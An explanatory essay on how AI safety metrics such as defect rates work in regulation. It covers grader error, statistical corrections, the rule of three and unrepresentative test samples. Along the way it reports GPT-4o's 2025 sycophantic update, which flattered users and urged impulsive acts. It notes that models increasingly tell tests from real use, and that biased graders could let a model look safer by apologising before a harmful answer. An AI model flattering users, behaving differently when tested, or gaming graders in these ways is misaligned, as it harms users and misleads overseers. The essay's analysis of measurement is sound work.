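# Safety Metrics in AI Regulation and What Compliance Numbers Show About Harm

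## Harm, defects and the numbers regulators ask for

A safety metric measures how often an AI system behaves in a way that its developer or a regulator considers unacceptable. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, auditors cite them, and lawmakers have begun to build legal duties around the tests that produce them. Many come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts and a method for scoring the replies. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical publications, describes a growing reliance on benchmarks for assurances of safety and serious concern about this among researchers in many fields.

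Suppose a company that sells a chatbot reports to a regulator that the chatbot's defect rate is 0.5%. The figure means that someone gave the chatbot a set of prompts, a grader compared the replies with a written definition of unacceptable output, and five in every thousand replies met that definition. The grader may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. Even if the figure is honest and exact, the regulator cannot learn from it whether the chatbot has hurt anyone, who wrote the definition, where the prompts came from, or whether the company kept adjusting the chatbot until the number fell.

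### Harm, harmful output, defect and compliance

Harm is something that happens to a person, such as an overdose, a lost pension or a worsened delusion. A harmful output is a reply that could cause harm if someone relied on it or misused it. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller to an automated test script has produced a harmful output but injured nobody. A person can also be harmed over months of replies, none of which looks bad on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small share of the people who use AI companion apps show patterns of increased loneliness. This doesn't establish that the apps contribute to the loneliness, but if they do, there may be no single message that caused it.

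A defect is an output that a grader marks as breaking a written definition, so the defect rate depends heavily on that definition. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected the replies of 13 open-source models to one set of prompts and scored the same replies by the methods of five published benchmarks. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI providers, but the share of replies scored as unsafe ranged from about 12%, under a method that requires specific harmful details, to 97%, under a method that counts almost any answer as unsafe. Without the 97% outlier, the range is still about 12% to 45%.

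Compliance means following a rule. The rule may limit the number of defects, prescribe a test, or only require a developer to run some test and keep a record. A compliance score is either the share of test outputs marked as meeting the desired behaviour or the result of a test that a rule prescribes. In the research literature, however, "compliance" often means that a model carries out a harmful request.

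Older regulators distinguish defects from harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats ground cinnamon as adulterated, and can take enforcement action, once it averages 400 or more insect fragments per 50 grams. The FDA's *Food Defect Levels Handbook* lists only defects that the agency presumes pose no inherent hazard to health, although its glossary describes mould on green coffee beans as a potential hazard because some moulds produce toxins. The FDA can also act against a food that harms consumers, whether or not the food exceeds a listed level. A chatbot's reply can likewise be defective without hurting anyone. For example, if a student asks about a novel and the reply quotes an insult from it, the reply may break a rule against abusive language.

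Car regulation separates compliance from safety in a similar way. According to *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a guide for owners from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a vehicle can be recalled either because it fails a federal safety standard or because it has a safety-related defect. A car that meets every standard must still be recalled if its steering parts break suddenly. Faulty radios and poor paint are defects too, but NHTSA has no jurisdiction over them.

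The clearest example of a harm that no test definition covered comes from OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations had "generally looked good", that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and that none of its pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its written principles already discouraged sycophancy, but graders had no definition of it to apply, so a defect rate from those tests could have been correct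 and still stayed low all week. OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns but gave no count of people harmed, so the case is evidence of an untested danger more than of a measured injury.

### The main kinds of number

A defect rate, also called a violation rate, is the share of test outputs that a grader marks as breaking the definition. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on such pass-or-fail proportions.

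A refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. A high rate can be good or bad depending on the prompts, since a model should refuse to help with a poisoning but should explain which household cleaners are dangerous to mix.

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a key. It suits questions with one right answer, though even then the result may not generalize beyond the test. For example, GPT-4 received a passing score on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job differs from the exam.

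An incident rate divides harmful events by the amount of use. NHTSA reasons this way when it weighs the number and severity of complaints against how many vehicles the manufacturer built and how long they have been on the road. The incident rate is the only one of these numbers based on events in people's lives, and it depends on somebody noticing and reporting them.

The other numbers are proxies. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters, such as refusals in place of harm. Proxies are unavoidable, and OpenAI calls its own offline evaluations proxies for how useful a model is to its users. In AI safety, however, proxies come in chains. Yu and colleagues describe how benchmark developers first turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, and then reduce the model's replies to scores. Each step can lose information. If a toxicity score falls by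 half, users' exposure to harm may not fall by half, because nobody has established how the scale relates to the harm users suffer.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is named for. That attribute, the "construct", is here safety or some part of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes construct validity as having measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from the theory of psychological testing, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in test results.

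A single safety score has trouble meeting that standard because safety may not be one attribute. Stewart and colleagues examined HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five datasets into one figure, and focused on four datasets that might all measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so the results barely distinguished between models. The fourth, HarmBench, still distinguished between them, but it mixes direct requests for harm with requests wrapped in a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers modelled the results of 81 AI models on HarmBench, a single tendency to refuse did not explain the pattern of passes and failures. Two models with equal scores may therefore be safe and unsafe in different respects. The average may still provide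 a rough overall ranking, as Stewart and colleagues accept, but it cannot support a claim that one model is safer in a particular respect.

Validity is separate from reliability, which is a test's tendency to give the same result when repeated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, treats reliability as necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can return the same score every time while missing much of what it is supposed to cover. If the invented chatbot scores 0.5% on ten successive runs, the regulator can be more confident in the figure but has no more evidence that the test covers the right things.

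A held-out test is one whose items and results have not been used for tuning. Tuning means making any change to a model, or choosing between versions of it, to improve its behaviour, and includes further training and filtering. A developer who tries ten versions on a test and releases the one with the best score has used the results for tuning, so the test is no longer held out, even if the questions were kept secret and out of the training data.

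Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and it has since spread to education, management and public administration. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a software firm that ties productivity to lines of code, which leads its programmers to write long and repetitive code. Before programmers were paid for it, the line count was a fair sign of their effort.

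### Why regulators want numbers

Regulators still have reason to want a number. Without one, they have to work from written descriptions, and developers tend to describe their own products favourably. If a percentage comes with a stated method, others can check it and show if it is false.

Numbers also allow comparison. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) write in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI evaluations appeal partly because one generic procedure can be run at scale on many systems, making them directly comparable along some dimension. An official who reads two companies' written accounts of their safety work may have no way to tell which product is worse, even if both accounts are thorough and sincere.

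Numerical limits are also easier to enforce, because a laboratory can count insect fragments, while a company can argue about the meaning of "unsafe" for years. When a carmaker contests a recall order in court, NHTSA bears the burden of proof, so it needs evidence that a judge can weigh. If a limit is published in advance, companies know what the agency expects before they spend money on a product. The same limit applies to large firms with good lawyers and small firms without them, and an inspector with a grudge cannot quietly change it.

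The most practical reason regulators ask for numbers is that they lack staff. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues looked at proposals for AI audits in the United States and found no agency well placed or well resourced to carry them out. When a food has no listed defect level, FDA specialists decide case by case, from evidence such as the lengths of hairs, the sizes of insect fragments and the distribution of filth in the sample. This evidence is probably better than a bare count, but each decision takes an expert, and no agency could review the conversations of a popular chatbot that way.

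*EvalSafetyGap* points out that a benchmark unsuitable as a broad label may still respond to a meaningful change in a model. If the invented chatbot's defect rate jumps from 0.5% to 5% after an update, somebody should find out why, even if the test is flawed.

This is a strong case for having numbers, but it doesn't settle which ones. A rule that measured the wrong thing would still allow for comparison, enforcement, equal treatment and economy, as long as everyone measured it in the same way. Guha and colleagues ask whether compliance with a rule is reasonably likely to reduce the harm it targets at a feasible cost. The question is especially relevant to AI because the companies that build and sell the systems also play a large part in designing the evaluations. Abdu and Jacobs object that policymakers nonetheless speak of these evaluations as if they were technical standards, which subject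 experts usually agree on and a recognised body typically approves. Khan and Hadfield-Menell observe that several current frameworks demand evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence. Developers then keep wide discretion over the prompts, the scoring method, the threshold and the form of the published result.

### From a good score to a safe system

To get from "the score is good" to "the system is safe", a regulator has to accept five premises.

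1. The grader marks what is harmful. If the definition is too loose or too strict, or the grader applies it badly, the 0.5% is a count of something else.

2. The sample covers the harms that matter and is large enough. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks in their review test only for risks that the designers had defined beforehand. Sycophancy in April 2025 was a risk that OpenAI's staff had discussed and its deployment tests had left out.

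3. The score is independent of the tuning. Otherwise a good result may reflect familiarity with the test. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had found their way into the training data by accident, and a developer can produce a similar effect by choosing among versions.

4. Behaviour in the test carries over to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* speaks of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict risk in the world. It adds that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use.

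5. The number keeps its meaning once a law or a market rewards it. The FDA guards against one way of losing it. A producer could blend a dirty batch of food with a clean one until the average passed, so the agency forbids the blending and treats the mixture as unlawful whatever its final count. A chatbot developer could get the same effect by adding easy prompts to a test.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. A regulator who is 90% confident of each, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only about 59% confident that all of them hold (0.9⁵). In practice the doubts are related, since a reward for low scores also encourages tuning to the test, and each premise can hold to a degree. If a premise is false, the score is no longer a reason to think the chatbot is safe, but that doesn't show the chatbot is dangerous.

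A regulator needs much less evidence to act on a bad score than to rely on a good one. If a competent grader finds instructions for suicide in replies to ordinary questions, the regulator has grounds to act, even if the sample was narrow and the developer had tuned the model on the same test.

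## How a defect rate is calculated and how its grader errs

The easiest way to see whether the grader marks what is harmful is to follow one defect rate from start to finish. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft uses language models to hold test conversations and grade them. Microsoft later reported defect rates of this kind for its own models.

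### From templates to a percentage

Specialists in a type of harm, such as violent content, first write templates that tell a simulated user how to behave. In one published template, a person searching the web with a chatbot's help mentions having read about a topic and asks for more information about it. A program fills in a name and a topic from a list, so one template can produce many conversations.

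A language model reads the completed template and plays the user, while the model under test replies. The tester only needs to exchange text with the model under test and doesn't need access to its internals. The tester can therefore run the same conversations against a competitor's chatbot or an older version of the model.

Another language model grades the finished conversations. Its guidelines, which the specialists also write, contain a definition of the harm, some graded examples and a definition of a defect. For each conversation it writes a score and its reasons, and a program extracts the score. The definition of a defect is often a severity threshold, which is the point on a harm scale from which an output counts as a defect. Magooda and colleagues give the example of a violence scale from 1 to 10 on which anything that scores 7 or more is a defect. They acknowledge that the choice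 depends partly on the policy of the organisation that builds the system. The last step is a division:

defect rate = conversations at or above the severity threshold ÷ all conversations

Suppose a grader scores ten replies on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 7 (extreme harm), and the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If a reply counts as a defect when it scores at or above the threshold, a threshold of 1 makes six of the ten replies defects, a rate of 60%. The same replies give a rate of 30% with a threshold of 3 and 10% with a threshold of 5. If a reply must score above the threshold to count, a threshold of 3 gives 20% instead of 30%. Magooda and colleagues count a score equal to the threshold as a defect in their example but not in their printed formula.

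Microsoft later put the threshold into the name of the metric. In the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers a family of small language models, DR-1 is the share of samples with a severity of 1 or more on a scale from 0 to 7, and DR-3 is the share with a severity of 3 or more. Microsoft used DR-1 for third-party content and for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. It used DR-3 for harmful content that a model produces when it continues or summarises a text. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) kept both labels. They are useful because readers can see which scores a rate excludes. A model with a DR-3 rate of zero may still have produced any number of replies that scored 1 or 2, and a company that switched from DR-1 to DR-3 could report a lower rate without changing its model.

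### The first results and how far to trust them

Magooda and colleagues tried the procedure on three unnamed models, using GPT-4 as both the simulated user and the grader. (A grader that shares its origin with the model it grades raises a further problem with tuning.) The models differed most in how often they reproduced copyrighted text and leaked their instructions. Model 1 reproduced protected song lyrics in 45.8% of the relevant conversations, against 17.9% for each of the other two. It revealed its hidden instructions in 79.4% of the conversations that tried to extract them, against 51.5% and 53%. The three models were almost level on violent content, at 17.1% to 17.7%. Those conversations were designed around violent themes, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary conversations turn violent.

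Magooda and colleagues suggested that Models 2 and 3 might be more suitable for products, partly because they leaked less protected material. The results for lyrics and news support this, but Model 1 leaked less from books, at 2.75% compared with 5.5% for the other two. Models 2 and 3 also had identical rates for lyrics, books and news, which the researchers said might mean the test needed more or better items. They did not report how many conversations each category included, so readers cannot tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

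To check GPT-4 as a grader, human graders and GPT-4 each scored 266 examples from 1 to 5 on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer stays within the documents supplied to the model. Their scores were identical in 60% of cases and no more than one point apart in 80.5%. In about 6% of cases they differed by three or four points, which is close to opposite verdicts on a five-point scale.

These figures are hard to interpret. The guidelines defined a 5 as an answer that follows from the documents, a 1 as an answer that contradicts them, and scores of 2 to 4 as cases the documents could not settle. A disagreement between a 2 and a 3 may therefore mean very little. But a one-point disagreement across a severity threshold changes whether an output counts as a defect. Magooda and colleagues did not measure how often two people agreed with each other, which they said was needed to know what level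 of agreement is acceptable. They also published agreement figures only for groundedness, and a grader that is good at comparing an answer with a document may be worse at recognising hate speech.

Microsoft's researchers treat every defect rate as relative, and a rate of 0% means only that the system did not appear to fail any test in the current set. They consider the rates useful for comparing systems on identical tests and for checking whether a fix has worked, but not for estimating the absolute likelihood of harm. They also warn that a badly designed test still produces a percentage, so its flaws may go unnoticed. The simulated user may not talk like real users, especially those from some demographic groups. The grader sometimes justified a score by citing parts of a conversation that did not exist, and sometimes gave the same conversation a different score on a second run. Microsoft's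 remedy was to grade each conversation several times, for example five or seven, and keep the majority result. That reduces random variation but not the mistakes that a grader makes every time.

### What grader error does to the number

A grader can miss a real defect or raise a false alarm about an acceptable output. Sensitivity is the share of real defects that it marks as defects, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The observed rate combines the defects it catches with its false alarms:

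observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are defective, it correctly flags 80 defects and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 acceptable outputs, or 198. The observed defect rate is therefore 2.78%. If the developer then fixes half of the defects, the grader correctly flags 40 of the remaining 50 and wrongly flags 199 acceptable outputs, so the observed rate is 2.39%. The observed rate has fallen by only about a seventh, although the true rate has halved.

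| True defect rate | Observed rate | Share of marked outputs that are real defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 2.39% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.78% | 29% |
| 5% | 5.90% | 68% |
| 20% | 17.60% | 91% |

With this grader, even a perfect model would have an observed defect rate of 2%. When defects are rare, a small rate of false alarms among the many acceptable outputs produces more false alarms than there are real defects. When defects are common, misses outnumber false alarms and the observed rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for answers that are correct or incorrect, and the point at which the bias changes direction. For the grader in the table, that point is a true defect rate of about 9%.

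Magooda and colleagues recommend treating the measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound, because overlooking harmful text is probably worse than flagging harmless text. This is a sensible precaution, but not every grader's measurement is a lower bound. At defect rates below 9%, the grader in the table overstates the number of defects.

This grader cannot have produced the 0.5% defect rate reported for the chatbot imagined earlier, because its false alarms alone would push the rate to about 2%. A grader that gives such a low rate must pass nearly all acceptable outputs, so the main danger is that it also passes harmful ones. If it misses half of the real defects and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 1%, twice what the company reported. A regulator who sees a very low rate should therefore ask about the grader's sensitivity first.

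Under the formula, comparing two models' rates also requires the grader to err at the same rates on both. For example, the grader's specificity might be 98% on Model A's replies but 96% on Model B's, perhaps because B writes more bluntly. If A has a true rate of 1% and B has a true rate of 0.5%, A scores 2.78% and B scores 4.38%, so B looks considerably worse despite having half as many defects. Grader error is less likely to explain a large gap. For it alone to explain the difference between 45.8% and 17.9% for song lyrics, GPT-4 would have to err far more often on one model's lyrics than on the other's, which seems unlikely.

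### Correcting the rate with human grades

A developer can correct much of this distortion by having people grade some of the same kind of output. The human grades provide estimates of the model grader's sensitivity and specificity, and rearranging the formula then gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 2.78%, this gives 0.0078 ÷ 0.78, or 1%, which is the correct rate. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper, and have long used it for imperfect screening tests.

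Lee and colleagues tested this correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. They had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the same replies and used a tenth of the human votes to correct its choices. For all six models tested, the corrected share of wins was closer to the human result than the raw share. The 95% confidence intervals, which are meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, did so 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. That may be tolerable for a model that wins about half of its comparisons, but it is too wide to distinguish a defect rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

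When defects are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. Suppose the true specificity is 98%. If the estimate from human grades is 97%, the corrected rate is −0.3%, which is impossible. If the estimate is 99%, the corrected rate is about 2.3%. People would have to grade roughly 750 acceptable outputs to estimate a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point, and the corrected rate could still fall anywhere from −0.3% to 2.3%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, applied the correction to a set of film data with only three human labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

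With so many human grades, a developer might get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model grader. Lee and colleagues derived a variance formula that shows when this is so. For the grader in the table and a true rate of 1%, the formula gives a margin of about ±1.2 percentage points when people grade 1,000 outputs to correct the model grader's marks, even if the model grader marks an unlimited number. Reporting the share of defects that people found in those 1,000 outputs gives a margin of about ±0.6 points. The correction is most useful when the grader is accurate and the true rate is near one half, but a well-tuned model's defect rate is normally far from that. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues examined was accurate enough to beat human grading alone on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

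Another way to reduce human grading is to measure the grader's errors once and reuse the estimates to correct other models' scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison. The paper defines a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology exam questions, its quality was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Reusing one set of error estimates for the biology answers produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In simulations with a true difference of five points, a large enough gap in grader quality made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one. The same arithmetic applies to safety comparisons, but exam answers and simulated data don't show how often those comparisons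 go wrong.

An alternative method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human-graded rate and refines it with the grader's marks. Fiedler found it more stable when the grader was poor. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of defects differs between the human-graded outputs and the outputs under test. That can easily happen, since a team studying a grader's mistakes may deliberately collect more defects than usual. Either method needs fresh human grades for each model if the grader's errors vary between models.

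The human grades must also be independent of the model's. In the catalogue study, people entered their labels on a form that showed the model's verdict, and the researchers acknowledged that this makes people more likely to agree with it. Inflated agreement makes a grader look more accurate than it is, so the correction removes too little error.

### How language models behave as safety graders

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a grader errs but not why. If the errors come from a feature that only some models' replies have, comparing those models with the others will be unfair.

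One such feature is an apology. Refusals of harmful requests usually include one, so a grader may have learned to associate apologies with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as graders, using 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other dangers. In one experiment, they paired each reply with a copy that was identical except for an added apology at the start. The two were equally safe, so a reliable grader should have declared a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy was 97 points out of a possible 100, and GPT-4o's was 83. Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points, while Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

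In a more realistic experiment, the graders compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added apologies to one model's replies. This changed the share of comparisons that the model won by up to 15 percentage points. Changing which reply came first had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. The graders agreed with the majority of three trained people in only 62% to 71% of cases, and those that agreed more often were not reliably better at ignoring apologies. A panel of three models with opposing biases did better than most single graders but was still influenced by apologies and order. These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and they compared pairs of replies instead of marking each one as a defect or not, so the percentages can't be inserted into the formula above. But they show that a model could look safer by learning to apologise before giving a harmful answer.

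A grader should also apply the definition it receives. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, had 13 graders, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify prompts as safe or unsafe, then changed the definition. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for neutral information. The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the graders changed about 5% on average. When the researchers removed the definition, accuracy on the original task stayed within two percentage points, which suggests that the graders had mostly been using a notion of safety acquired in training.

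The graders seem to have understood the instructions. When Alloula and colleagues asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe" and left the concept of safety out of the prompt, the graders followed the altered definitions more than twice as well. Most of them could also apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and one other model got 15% to 45% of the answers wrong when that rule required them to call dangerous prompts safe.

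Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found a more favourable result in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They had graders judge records of AI agents at work under a strict safety policy and then under a lenient one. Across five models, 32% to 71% of verdicts on 200 records changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, as they should. The difference from Alloula's result may come from the material graded. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous records, on which a lenient policy can change the verdict more easily, while Alloula and colleagues asked graders to contradict what training had probably taught them about self-harm and sexual content.

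The same experiment also revealed errors when Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people confirmed that each new version was equivalent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of the verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the identical prompt was rerun. Their conclusion that graders react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones seems too harsh, because the real change of policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as rewording did in every model. For the largest grader, GPT-5.6-sol, rewording had no effect beyond the usual variation between runs, but that variation was 6.3%, far larger than the defect rates developers like to report.

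Graders also do better with some harms than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six models as graders on about 350 queries, with replies translated into five other languages. Most graders were fairly consistent about violence and similar overt dangers, but much less consistent about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of that advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other five tended to accept it. A company's defect rate for financial advice could therefore depend mainly on which grader it picked.

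That study also shows why a high agreement figure can mislead. One grader, Command A, gave the same safety verdict in different languages 98.7% of the time for the regulated advice. But its score on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.09, because the grader had called nearly everything safe. Alpha can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates, so the score doesn't prove that the grader was bad, but the 98.7% is still poor evidence that it was good. If 1% of outputs are defects, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human grader 99% of the time, yet its sensitivity is zero because it catches none of the defects.

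Graders may also be less accurate on replies unlike those used to validate them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared automated graders with 6,642 human labels on such replies and found the graders only slightly better than chance on average. However, the sample contained only replies that another automated grader had already flagged, so it probably included more hard cases than usual.

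### Why developers use model graders anyway

Alloula and colleagues describe language models as the primary way to evaluate safety at scale, and developers' system cards report many rates of the kind these graders produce. In its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and a low rate of unnecessary refusals. In long conversations about elections, it counted fewer "failed and borderline responses" than for Opus 4.8. A borderline category is informative, but the defect rate still depends on the threshold, since a developer who counts borderline replies as defects will report a higher rate than one who doesn't. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that developers use different graders and reporting conventions, which makes their scores hard to compare. According to Lee and colleagues, evaluations that use model graders typically give the raw share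 with no confidence interval. Readers cannot work out the true rate from that share without knowing the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

Defenders of model graders can fairly reply that human grades aren't fully reliable either, and that people could never do all the grading. If a person needs two minutes to grade a conversation, 10,000 conversations take more than 300 hours, and a developer may want to repeat the test on every new version. The work can also be distressing. The people who graded prompts for Alloula and colleagues received a warning about the content, could skip anything upsetting and had access to mental health support. Schwinn and colleagues had people grade only the replies that an automated grader had flagged, because grading the rest would have used up their budget. This kind of check can find false alarms but not the harmful replies that the automated grader missed.

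Human graders also disagree. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 assignments completed by hired graders and agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether a reply was harmful. In one collection used by Weng and colleagues, about a tenth of the records were safe on a lenient human reading and unsafe on a strict one. Experts such as clinicians can differ too. Magooda and colleagues write that people with different experiences of harm will grade differently, so a majority vote may overrule the group that a reply would hurt.

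Human disagreement is a good reason not to demand perfection from a model grader, but it doesn't make the model's grades more accurate. The correction formula assumes each output has a true label, and Lee and colleagues say they treat human disagreement as absent or already resolved. If competent people applying the same definition disagree on one reply in twenty, a fall in the defect rate from 1% to 0.5% may depend on whose grades are treated as correct.

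## What a low rate says about rare, severe and common harms

Even a perfect grader can only grade the outputs that a test produces. Suppose it checks 1,000 replies from the invented chatbot and finds no defects, and the chatbot then holds ten million conversations with the public. The observed defect rate is zero, but the regulator still has to estimate how many defects those ten million conversations might contain and how severe they could be.

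### What 1,000 clean tests rule out

Surgeons had a similar problem in the 1990s, when some of them reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them that an operation can still carry a risk of harm that did not occur in the series. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

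The rule follows from the chance of a clean run. If each reply has a probability p of being a defect, independently of the others, the chance that n replies in a row are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the true defect rate is 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 defects in ten million comparable conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to tell. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1%, or 10,000 defects in ten million conversations, would still pass all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time. A developer would need three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million. Similarly, a carmaker would need to test a driverless car over an enormous number of miles to show that it is safe.

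A rate above zero is also uncertain. If the chatbot's reported 0.5% came from five defects in 1,000 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%, which means about 16,000 to 116,000 defects in ten million conversations.

The rule of three requires independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback specify in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Test conversations are often not independent, because a program can produce many of them from one template by changing a name or a topic. Suppose the 1,000 tests came from 50 templates with 20 conversations each. If the chatbot treats all the conversations from a template alike, the developer has in effect run 50 tests, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%. If the conversations are only partly alike, the limit falls between the two. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by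 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation within a group. With 20 conversations per template and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 tests count as about 208 independent tests, which gives a limit of roughly 1.4%.

Developers can try to extrapolate instead of running millions of tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 or more. For 10,000 queries, the average error of its preferred method, on a logarithmic scale, fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. An error of 1.29 still means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of more than three. Another method, which assumed that risk follows a log-normal distribution, hardly improved with more tests, so the forecast depends heavily on an assumption about queries that nobody has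 run.

### Test items are seldom a random sample of use

The 0.3% limit applies only to the population from which the developer drew the tests at random. A random sample of last month's conversations would support a claim about last month's use, but few benchmarks are built from a sample like that. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, including 7.0% that used only random sampling. Another 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to obtain. Most of the 445 test abilities such as reasoning, but safety benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely on single, isolated exchanges.

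When a test sample leaves out part of real use, it sets no upper limit on the defect rate in that part. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's conversations are of a kind the tests left out, such as long exchanges with someone in distress. The 1,000 clean tests then limit the defect rate to 0.3% only in the other 99%. If a fifth of the untested conversations go wrong, they add 20,000 defects per ten million conversations. If all of them go wrong, the overall rate could be as high as 1.3%. Running more tests of the original kind would give the developer no information about the missing 1%.

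The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two measures of performance. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because it accounts for chance in which questions were chosen for the test. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

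If a developer runs each of 1,000 prompts 100 times and finds no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate for those prompts is about 0.003%. The upper limit for the wider population of similar prompts is still about 0.3%, because the developer has sampled only 1,000 of them. That population may also differ from the prompts the public types.

Repeated runs can also show whether failures are spread across prompts or concentrated in a few. A 5% defect rate could mean that every prompt fails once in twenty attempts, or that one prompt in twenty fails every time. In the second case, the developer might fix the problem by finding out what the failing prompts have in common. In a NIST example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. The models were more consistent from run to run on each word problem about a table of penguins than on each logic question, but their scores varied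 more from one penguin problem to the next.

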